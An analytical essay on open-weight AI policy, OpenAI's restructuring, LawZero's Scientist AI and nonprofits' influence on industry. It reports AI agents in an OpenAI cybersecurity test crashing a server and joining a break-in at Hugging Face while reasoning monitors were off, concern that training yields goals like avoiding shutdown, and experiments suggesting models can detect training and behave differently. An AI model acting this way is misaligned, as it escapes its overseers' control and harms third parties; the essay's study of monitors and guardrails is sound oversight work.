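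In July 2026 Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models and set off a public dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies had warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei was concerned that a developer can't withdraw such a model or update its safeguards. OpenAI warned about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Both companies sell access to closed models, and critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said stricter scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competition.

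On 24 July a group of companies published a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* shows 25 original signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, OpenAI and two nonprofit model developers, EleutherAI and Open Athena, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Many signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips, computing or services that people use with open models.

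The letter acknowledges that nobody can control published weights. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many outside researchers can find and repair faults, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. This is a version of the argument from inspection, but the letter calls only for open weights, and researchers often need the training data to find the cause of a fault.

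Anthropic didn't sign, and published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It said that it wasn't seeking a ban, and called for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei was especially worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while organising a defence would take years.

The letter's signatories support testing and Anthropic accepts open weights, so they disagree mainly about when a restriction is justified. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable rule for a product that its maker can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, so the harm could continue after everyone agreed it was real. Testing before release is a better rule for the most capable models. It should cover closed models too, as Tech Policy Press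 argues, because some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved them.

Such a rule doesn't have to burden small developers. OpenAI later proposed limiting frontier safety requirements to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems, and said these rules shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". The proposal would not currently cover any public-interest developer.

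A broad crackdown on distillation could affect Ai2 and the Swiss team more, since both relied on companies' models for part of their safety training. Anthropic wants much narrower action, against industrial-scale distillation of closed models. But supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also restrict independently developed models.

James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, agrees with the letter's aim but thinks it asks for too little. In his interview with Stanford HAI, he says researchers need the training data to study how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions and how fairly the model represents different groups. The work on Olmo supports this point. He also wants universities to build leading-edge systems themselves, because they can plan beyond a single product cycle. His proposal leaves open what a university should do if its system is too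 dangerous to publish.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, rejects "openness at all costs" and takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. But he doesn't want a handful of companies to decide who can do frontier AI research. He points to an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism.

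His alternative is a research commons where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, capable models and support staff. Governments, donors and companies would fund it, though he admits that its budget couldn't match those of the largest companies. He compares safety to error correction in medicine and aviation, where people improved the technology by openly finding mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can recall published weights the way a regulator can ground a faulty aircraft. Still, a commons could let many scientists study a model without publishing its weights.

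### If a public-interest developer reached the frontier

Suppose a commons like Konwinski's trained a frontier model and found, just before release, that it could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Publishing the weights would violate any serious safety standard. Keeping them private would mean that taxpayers and donors had paid for another closed model. Filtering the training data might prevent this problem, but skill at cyberattacks would be harder to filter out because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

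No public-interest developer is close enough to the frontier yet to have to decide whether to publish everything, but anyone who funds one to get there should agree on an answer beforehand.

A licence that forbids harmful uses, like BLOOM's, gives the developer grounds for legal action against a company that openly sells a forbidden product, but someone planning an attack will ignore it. In *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), the Open Source Initiative backed a university-led call for more open American models, mainly because such models allow local control and lower costs. A restrictive licence would reduce that local control without stopping the most dangerous users.

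In a staged release, a developer gives the weights to a few trusted groups first and widens access if they find no serious problem. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more capable models, and perhaps giving some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as medical databases restrict access. A delay would hold researchers back fairly little, and it would give software companies time to fix security holes the model can find. The delay would help less in biology if defences take years to develop. Every extra holder also adds a risk of theft or leaks. If 50 universities each had a 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40%.

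Researchers can also run experiments on a model without having its weights. Tan and colleagues describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that hosts open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers examine and alter their internal calculations. A similar service could host private weights. Ahsan and colleagues used NNsight, the service's companion software, to study medical bias, so they could probably have done that study through such a service.

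The developer shouldn't be able to cut off researchers whose findings it dislikes. Tan and colleagues suggest making access for auditors a condition of public funding, keeping old versions of the model available, and having someone other than the developer host the model. The host would have to vet researchers and protect the weights from theft, and somebody would have to pay for the computing every year.

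Supervised access looks like the best option for a model with a dangerous ability, especially if the developer still publishes most of the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data, while most of the immediate danger comes from the weights. A rich rival could use the data to train its own version, but most attackers couldn't afford a frontier training run. The developer could also publish smaller models trained on the same data for anyone to study, although these might not show every behaviour of the large one.

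Users who need to run the model themselves would lose the most. The canton of Ticino couldn't install a supervised frontier model in its own data centre, so it would have to keep using a weaker public model, though that may be enough for translating letters.

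## Whether freedom from profit protects safety

Deciding in advance what to do with a dangerous model helps only if the developer sticks to the decision when money and reputation are at stake. A common argument for public-interest developers is that they are more likely to do so:

1. Commercial pressure leads companies to weaken or ignore their safety commitments.
2. Nonprofit or public control removes that pressure.
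3. So nonprofit and public developers keep their commitments better.

The argument that freedom from profit protects safety assumes that commercial pressure weakens safety commitments and that nonprofits escape this pressure. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim. The Future of Life Institute found that four large companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. The second claim is more doubtful, because a nonprofit that needs a lot of computing depends on whoever supplies it. The argument also assumes that no other pressure replaces profit. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has no private investors, yet it missed the deadline it had accepted in Seoul for publishing its risk thresholds.

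### How OpenAI changed its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Elon Musk, one of its founders, put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is more than the whole Olmo 3 project may have cost, but less than 1% of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu think OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. By 2019 OpenAI had concluded that donations couldn't pay for the computing it wanted, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. From then on OpenAI owed investors a return, so it was no longer a public-interest developer.

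OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified that they had doubted his truthfulness, UNB reports. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the laboratory without its staff.

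In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors. In decisions about safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

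The change also removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit a stake now worth nearly $200 billion. This gives the nonprofit a financial interest in the company it oversees. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the nonprofit's stake would lose about $2 billion in value, twice the minimum that the nonprofit planned in March to spend over the following year.

### Whether OpenAI has kept its concessions

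Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", rated OpenAI on each of the 20 concessions in September.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The safety committee can delay releases; OpenAI stays in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The nonprofit's directors put the mission first; leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
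| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; the nonprofit gets enough staff; most company directors are independent |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | OpenAI publishes a yearly report; a second director serves only the nonprofit |

"Presumed compliant" means the campaign saw no sign of a breach, though in most of these cases OpenAI had published little that would confirm compliance.

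The best evidence in OpenAI's favour comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. He testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. The nonprofit has therefore used its power, although outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why.

The most damaging evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of its cybersecurity tests, but they advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Its software for monitoring models' reasoning hadn't been running on those tests.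 The company hasn't said whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings.

Resuming so quickly suggests that the company was in a hurry, but the incident doesn't prove that profit was the cause. A university laboratory could also misread a warning or forget to turn on a monitor. A clearer sign of weakening is OpenAI's second safety framework, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. In the older framework, OpenAI promises to stop further development if a model reaches a critical level of ability in certain areas. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework omits this promise, and that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework. The promise to stop development is therefore harder to enforce than the weaker commitments in the new framework.

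OpenAI has responded to some of the criticism. It paused some training and testing when a model called Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks, and in August it announced new safeguards. In September the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, dismisses this as the bare minimum because the other nine directors still sit on both boards. Bret Taylor, who chairs both, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with concessions that made the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety.

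On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. California sued OpenAI the same day over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its AI, according to *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026). The claims are unproven, but the state making them had negotiated the concessions a year earlier.

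Commercial pressure may soon increase. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June to sell shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that its nonprofit would keep all its powers after the company goes public.

### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its original purpose, and the case might have established how far a charity can go in becoming a business. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal.

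OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about the plan for a for-profit company since at least 2017. They said he had pushed for one himself and had registered a company for the purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Neither side is neutral, since Musk runs a competing AI business and OpenAI was defending itself. But if the lawyers are right, OpenAI's best-known critic once thought the organization needed investors.

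OpenAI's history is mainly evidence about nonprofits that try to reach the frontier. Ai2 has built smaller models and hasn't had to take investors.

### How LawZero's Scientist AI works

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to do a different kind of work. At its launch, LawZero (2025) said it was a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". By July 2026 it had about 40 staff in Montreal (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

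Most chatbots learn by imitating human writing and then by producing answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks both kinds of training can give an AI goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. His alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate what is true without pursuing goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design that works roughly like this:

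1. Software labels the training text by source. "The bank is safe" becomes "the bank's chairman said on Monday that the bank is safe". Only such things as direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. To explain why the chairman said the bank was safe, it has to consider whether the bank really is safe, as well as other explanations, such as his wish to calm customers.
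3. For harder questions, another component, the Explainer, suggests possible explanations. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and combines the results.
4. Training uses a fixed collection of data. It never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so it doesn't push the Predictor towards answers that change events.
5. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides what to ask and which answers to release. It can also ask how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

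Suppose an AI agent at a hospital wants to run a program on a server that holds patient records. The Explainer suggests that the program might contain a hidden command to copy the records elsewhere. The Predictor puts the chance of this at 2%. It estimates a 90% chance of a leak if the command is there and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a leak is:

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.002 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

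If nobody runs the program, the chance is 0.1%. The guardrail compares the two using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm:

log(0.02/0.98) − log(0.001/0.999) ≈ 3.0

With a threshold of 2, the guardrail would block the program. A routine backup that raised the chance of a leak from 0.1% to 0.3% would score 1.1 and could go ahead.

However, an action that raised the risk from 10% to 30% would score only 1.35 on this comparison, so the same threshold would let it through. A hospital would therefore also want a limit on the probability itself. An earlier version of the guardrail, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), sets such a limit. It also accounts for different readings of a safety rule, such as whether "don't expose patient data" prohibits sharing records with another hospital.

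### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero's main result is a mathematical limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training favours any of the possible Predictors, they can be grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the proof doesn't provide real ones.

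Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a harmful plan would usually need many wrong safety judgements that fit together. If a plan needed ten, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of all ten would be one in 10 billion. But mistakes with a common cause aren't independent. A Predictor whose training data didn't cover a new kind of cyberattack might misjudge every step of it. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by missing data.

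LawZero has also run experiments on existing models, including Ai2's Olmo. Researchers disturbed a model's internal calculations at one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. LawZero reports that the models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, a technique that some developers use in training. A model that can detect dropout might therefore be able to detect when it is in training, and could behave differently afterwards.

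These findings are useful, but LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of a working Scientist AI. Even the labelling software in the first step is still only a set of requirements.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A Scientist AI might not be capable enough to act as a guardrail. If it can't follow an agent's code, it might approve a cyberattack. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models as guardrails first, and training a full Scientist AI from scratch later. The adapted version could be ready much sooner, but it would start from a model that had learned by imitating people, which Bengio wants to avoid. A guardrail may not need to be as capable as the agent it checks, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. This helps less if the agent hides what it is doing, a problem that Bengio and colleagues accept needs more research.

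Another objection is that prediction may not stay free of goals. If an AI forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A forecast that the bank would survive might also have come true, so the choice of forecast can affect whether the bank fails. In the 2026 design, the separate code makes such choices using rules that people can check. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long-term scheme harder to carry out.

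Bengio and colleagues also argue that a theory of the world with a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one, and their method favours short theories. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. This is a good reason to doubt that the best theory would include a hidden agenda, but a neural network only approximates that theory. The 2026 paper concedes that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and the Explainer wouldn't reveal those.

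Someone else could also add goals to the system deliberately. According to the 2025 paper, feeding the system's answers and new observations back into its next question would turn it into an agent. If LawZero published the weights, anyone could do this and leave out the guardrail. LawZero may therefore have to keep tighter control of its model than most public-interest developers do.

Companies may not want to use LawZero's guardrail, because checks slow agents down and sometimes block useful work. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, hopes to work with companies including Cohere. Patriquin points out that some insurers have refused to cover losses caused by AI, which could give businesses a reason to pay for a guardrail. But a company also has to keep the guardrail switched on, and LawZero's customers will still have investors even if LawZero has none. OpenAI had monitoring software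 and didn't run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### What replaces the pressure for profit

In September 2026, LawZero announced C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany, 15 months after declaring that it wanted insulation from governments. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would help build AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms" (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). There is no sign that either government has interfered, but a minister who has presented a project as a national achievement may not welcome news that it doesn't work.

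Politicians also like to announce launch dates, and a team under pressure to meet one might shorten its safety tests. Marin had no investors but still worked to a deadline, and it responded by choosing a cautious design, so a deadline doesn't always make a developer careless. Safety tests are more vulnerable to deadlines than model design is, because they come near the end of a project, when the least time is left.

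Donors have priorities too. LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. A donor like that is more likely to complain about too little safety work than too much, but it might be less interested in everyday problems, such as wrong advice about benefits.

A developer that relies on gifts of chips might hesitate to recommend a limit on large training runs, because chipmakers profit when AI developers build ever larger models. In July 2026 LawZero accepted computing resources from Nvidia that it said would be "essential" to training and testing parts of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). Nvidia also supports Ai2, and the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife paid for Marin's latest chips. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has asked these developers for favours, but a developer that hopes for another gift might keep quiet without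 being asked.

Selling products would make LawZero less dependent on donors, and Patriquin reports that it is already developing some. Its customers might then include the companies whose AI it wants to check, and those companies could switch to another supplier if LawZero blocked too much.

These pressures are probably less dangerous than profit, mainly because not all of them push developers to release models quickly. A developer with several funders can also disappoint one of them without losing all its support, though this protects it less when only one funder can supply the chips.

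### How to find out who keeps commitments better

A fair test would start with a list of specific promises from companies and public-interest developers, each with a date and a way to check it. Researchers would then count how many each group kept, weakened or missed. They would need to compare promises that were similarly hard to keep, because a developer with weak models can easily keep a promise not to release a dangerous one.

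There isn't enough evidence for such a test yet. If companies kept 60% of their promises and public-interest developers kept 80%, researchers would need about 80 promises from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. They would need more if many of the promises came from the same developer. The Seoul commitments include only one public-interest developer, the Technology Innovation Institute.

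The evidence on data is more encouraging. The Swiss team excluded some text because website owners had later opted out, and LAION withdrew its image dataset before Stanford published its findings. Holding back a capable model after months of expensive training would be a much harder test than either of these decisions.

More disclosure would make the comparison easier. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish when its safety committee delayed a release, what staff and money the committee has, and how it learned of safety incidents. Ai2, the Swiss team and LawZero could publish similar records and any conditions on their funding. LawZero could start by publishing its agreements with Canada, Germany and Nvidia and stating who would make the final decision if one of them objected to a delay.

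## Whether these developers change industry practice

A public-interest developer with few users could still make AI safer if large companies copied what it does. This is hard to check, because a company may adopt a practice for its own reasons after a nonprofit has used it. The evidence for influence is good if a practice meets four conditions:

1. A public-interest developer used it before companies did.
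2. Companies adopted it later.
3. A document links the two, such as a citation or a company's statement about where its software came from.
4. Companies probably wouldn't have adopted it anyway.

The last condition is always a judgement. Without it, a nonprofit would get credit for ideas that several companies were about to have.

| Practice | Public-interest developer first? | Companies adopted it? | Document linking them? | Unlikely otherwise? |
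|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using EleutherAI's testing library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" | Yes, Ai2 | Yes | The name is the link | Yes, but a name changes little |
| The training method behind that name | No | Yes | Not established | No |
| Filtering dangerous science out of pretraining data | No, OpenAI was earlier | Yes | Not established | No |
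| Applying new opt-outs to old copies of web pages | Possibly, the Swiss team | Unknown | Not established | Yes |
| Publishing training data | No, Google did so in 2019 | A few, including Nvidia | Not established | Doubtful |

### EleutherAI's testing library

EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness lets a developer run many standard tests on many models with the same settings, which can change scores considerably. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compared two common ways of asking multiple-choice science questions. In one, the prompt lists lettered options and the model picks a letter. In the other, the prompt omits the list, and the software selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Mistral 7B scored 72.4% with the lettered options and 50.1% without them, while Falcon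 7B scored 25.9% with them and 40.2% without. A company could therefore beat a rival just by choosing the format that suits its own model.

Companies use EleutherAI's *lm-eval* library. Its download page lists Nvidia and Cohere among dozens of organisations that use it internally. EleutherAI has an interest in making the list long, but Nvidia confirms its own entry by distributing a version it describes as based on EleutherAI's code.

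However, the library often follows the companies. When people who train large models agree on how to run a test, EleutherAI adopts their method, even over the test's official version. Biderman and colleagues explain that model trainers are harder to influence than people who mainly test models, and that many users will copy the trainers anyway. Nvidia used its own alternative testing program for most of its published results on one recent model, according to *nemotron 3 super 120b a12b*.

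EleutherAI recommends that developers publish their test code and prompts so that others can repeat the results, but companies have been much slower to follow this advice than to adopt EleutherAI's software. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published test results for their main model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published what outsiders would need to reproduce them.

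Developers would have tested their models without EleutherAI. OpenAI has released testing code, and Stanford has built a library called HELM. But results would probably be harder to compare. Biderman and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of three versions of the same exam, from EleutherAI, HELM and the exam's creators. The versions gave very different scores and even ranked the models differently. EleutherAI deserves credit for giving many developers a common default for testing, but this doesn't make anyone delay releasing a dangerous model.

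### Ai2 and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, so nobody has to judge them by hand. The model tries each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Nvidia used a version called GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, to train its Nemotron 3 Super model in mathematics, code and other subjects. GRPO compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

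advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training therefore strongly favours what the model did in the two successful attempts. If all eight attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason to discard problems that are too easy, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3.

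Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, writes on Interconnects that the institute coined the method's name in its paper on Tülu 3, a project from autumn 2024. The team wanted to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3, starting from Meta's base model. The name is now standard in the field.

The idea predates Ai2's work. Game-playing programs had learned from wins and losses for years, and OpenAI had already announced o1, a model it trained to reason with reinforcement learning, in September 2024. Unlike OpenAI, Ai2 published a recipe that others could follow, which probably helped researchers outside the largest companies. But those companies were already moving in the same direction and would almost certainly have used the method without Ai2.

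Even if Ai2 had invented the method, it would be an odd example of a nonprofit making the industry safer, because a model that reasons better about code is also better at finding security holes. Public-interest developers can't assume that every practice they spread will improve safety.

### Filtering and publishing training data

EleutherAI's experiments with filtered models, published in August 2025, seem a better candidate because they concern safety directly. OpenAI released gpt-oss the same month and reported in its model card that it had removed hazardous biological material from the pretraining data by reusing filters from GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, more than a year earlier, so OpenAI can't have got the practice from EleutherAI's experiments.

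Anthropic also published filtering experiments in August 2025. It reported that filtering cut a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, while preserving its useful abilities. Three groups were working on the idea at about the same time, so the companies probably didn't need EleutherAI to suggest it.

EleutherAI and its partners added publicly checkable evidence about how well filtering holds up after release. Companies that publish model weights have the most to gain from these results, but it is difficult to tell whether they have acted on them. Wan and colleagues, for example, gave Alibaba no points for disclosure of risks or safeguards. A company that says little about its data could copy a nonprofit's filter without outsiders knowing.

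The same problem affects opt-outs. Companies let website owners block their crawlers before Apertus existed, and OpenAI published instructions for blocking its own in August 2023. More unusually, the Swiss team applied recent opt-outs to older copies of pages. A company would have little reason to do this alone, because it would give up text that its competitors could keep. If one did, the Swiss example would deserve some of the credit.

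Publishing training data did not start with public-interest developers. Google released the data, code and weights for its T5 model in 2019. EleutherAI, Ai2 and others continued the practice as the leading companies became more secretive. Nvidia is now a partial exception. It says it has disclosed all the datasets behind Nemotron 3 Super, and it has released the data and practice environments it used for reinforcement learning. Nvidia may have learned from open projects, but it also had a good commercial reason to make training easier, because it sells chips to people who train models.

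### What the Transparency Index shows

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a way to track how much developers disclose. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each developer's main model on 100 points, such as whether the developer states how much data it used, with no partial credit. In the 2025 edition, 34 points concern the resources used to build the model, including data and computing. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern what happens after release.

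Two researchers score each point separately, then settle any disagreements. In 2025, their initial scores matched on 89% of 1,300 decisions. Companies can then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised their scores that year by almost ten points on average. The team has a stake in openness because one of the researchers, Percy Liang, helped start Marin, but it publishes its questions and the companies' reports.

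| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | They searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, with Hugging Face and ServiceNow, 85 | 14 of the 19 developers they contacted sent reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | 7 of the 23 companies they contacted sent reports; they researched 6 others themselves |

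Companies' average transparency scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the method changed both times. In 2024 the researchers began asking developers for reports, and information that had not been public before added 14.2 points to the average score, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2025 they left only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several stricter, so the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed.

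There is better evidence of a retreat from transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of developers willing to send a report fell from 74% to 30%. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest.

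Developers with open data did well while the Index included them. In 2023 BigScience's BLOOMZ, which the researchers scored together with Hugging Face, was one of the four entries well above the average. BigCode, an open collaboration that builds models for writing code, ranked first in 2024 and got all 32 points then available for data, labour, computing and other resources. BigCode depends on support from two companies, much as BigScience depended on Hugging Face.

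The 2025 edition left out nonprofit and academic developers because their practices differ from those of companies, so it has no scores for Ai2 or the Swiss team. It still shows how far companies are from matching them. For disclosing properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, companies earned 15% of the points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. OpenAI and Anthropic each got at most three of the 34 points for resources. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Outsiders can work this out for Olmo because Ai2 publishes the training data.

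IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything. It got all 34 points for resources and reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which only $2 million went to the final pretraining run. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may want to know what they are buying, which would explain IBM's openness at least as well as the example set by BigCode or Ai2.

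### Why tools spread more easily than restraints

EleutherAI's library saves a company work, and the company can use it without disclosing anything. Full disclosure adds work and can add legal risk. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case brought by authors, and a company that lists its training data may help other authors sue. Companies also treat their data and computing as competitive advantages.

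The 2025 Index fits this explanation. All 13 companies published terms of use and a record of changes to their models, which help customers and offer some legal protection. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. The companies' practices seem to depend more on how burdensome a disclosure is than on whether a nonprofit has already shown how to make it.

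Tan and colleagues go further, arguing that free tools can strengthen the companies that open developers hope to counterbalance. Volunteers contribute tests, data and training techniques, which closed laboratories can use without giving anything back. Volunteers who use a company's coding assistant may also send that company their code, corrections and reasons for rejecting an answer, all of which are valuable for training. Open assistants exist, but running the best models through them can cost several times as much as the company's own subscription.

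Staff also move from nonprofit and public developers to companies, as when Microsoft hired people from Ai2. Their new employers decide what to publish, and hiring people from an open project doesn't commit a company to openness. Mistral and Cohere both gained from the work of former BigScience contributors. Yet Mistral's transparency score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, when it received no points for disclosing data or computing, and Cohere declined to take part in the scoring in either year. The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, because the researchers scored one of its open-weight models in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

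Meta has been the best-known corporate supporter of open weights. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg explaining that wider use would help improve Llama. That is a business strategy, and Meta can drop it when the business changes. Meta's transparency score fell by about half between 2024 and 2025, while Llama was still open-weight. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last of the family and that Meta was turning to closed models. Companies can also return to open weights. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had done so in the previous six weeks. Neither change seems to have much to do with nonprofits' example.

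### Whether public models change what regulators expect

Supporters of public-interest developers can reply that regulators could press companies to copy them. If a company tells a regulator that it can't describe its training data, the regulator can point to a developer that has done so with far less money. In 2024, 96 of the Index's 100 points were each satisfied by at least one developer, so nearly all of the disclosures were possible. A company could object that BigCode's model was smaller and worked mainly with code, but it would then have to argue about the cost of disclosure instead of claiming that it can't be done.

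The EU's duties on training data are older than Apertus, so Apertus can't have been the evidence that persuaded legislators to adopt them. Earlier projects such as BLOOM could have contributed. Wan and colleagues write that the EU's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress drew on the 2023 Index, which had scored BLOOMZ. But this is the Index team's own account of its influence, and BLOOMZ was only one of ten models in that edition. The evidence would be much stronger if a law, code or official explanation cited a public model as the reason for thinking a duty practical.

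The Index has probably changed companies' behaviour more directly than any public model has. AI21 Labs and Writer first disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models in their 2024 reports. In 2025 some companies published new information about how they protect their weights from theft, and eight of the 13 companies now disclose this. The researchers asked each company specific questions and published the scores, which puts more pressure on a company than an open model elsewhere does. But companies can refuse to answer, and most of those contacted in 2025 did not send a report. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to fix the worst gaps, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

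Public models may have a slower effect through the people who study them. Lambert argues that open research sets the language people use to understand AI and trains the next generation of researchers. Many graduate students at a leading university he recently visited told him they were building on Olmo. Some of them will work for large companies or regulators. Those at companies may have little say over what their employers disclose, but someone at a regulator who has traced a model's answers back to its training data will know what to ask for and will be harder to persuade that no developer could provide it.

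## What funding would make them viable

Regulators can point to Apertus or Olmo as an example only while someone keeps paying for new versions. A developer is viable if it can afford its chosen target every year, including safety work, and could survive losing any one of its funders. A modest annual income might meet both conditions, which a large grant for a single model doesn't.

### What each target costs

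A developer might aim to release a fully open model about once a year that scientists can study and that is good enough for narrow jobs such as translation. It might instead try to make the best model of its size, or to match the most capable models of any size.

| Yearly cost | Research model kept current | Best model of its size | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $20 million | $200 million | $20 billion |
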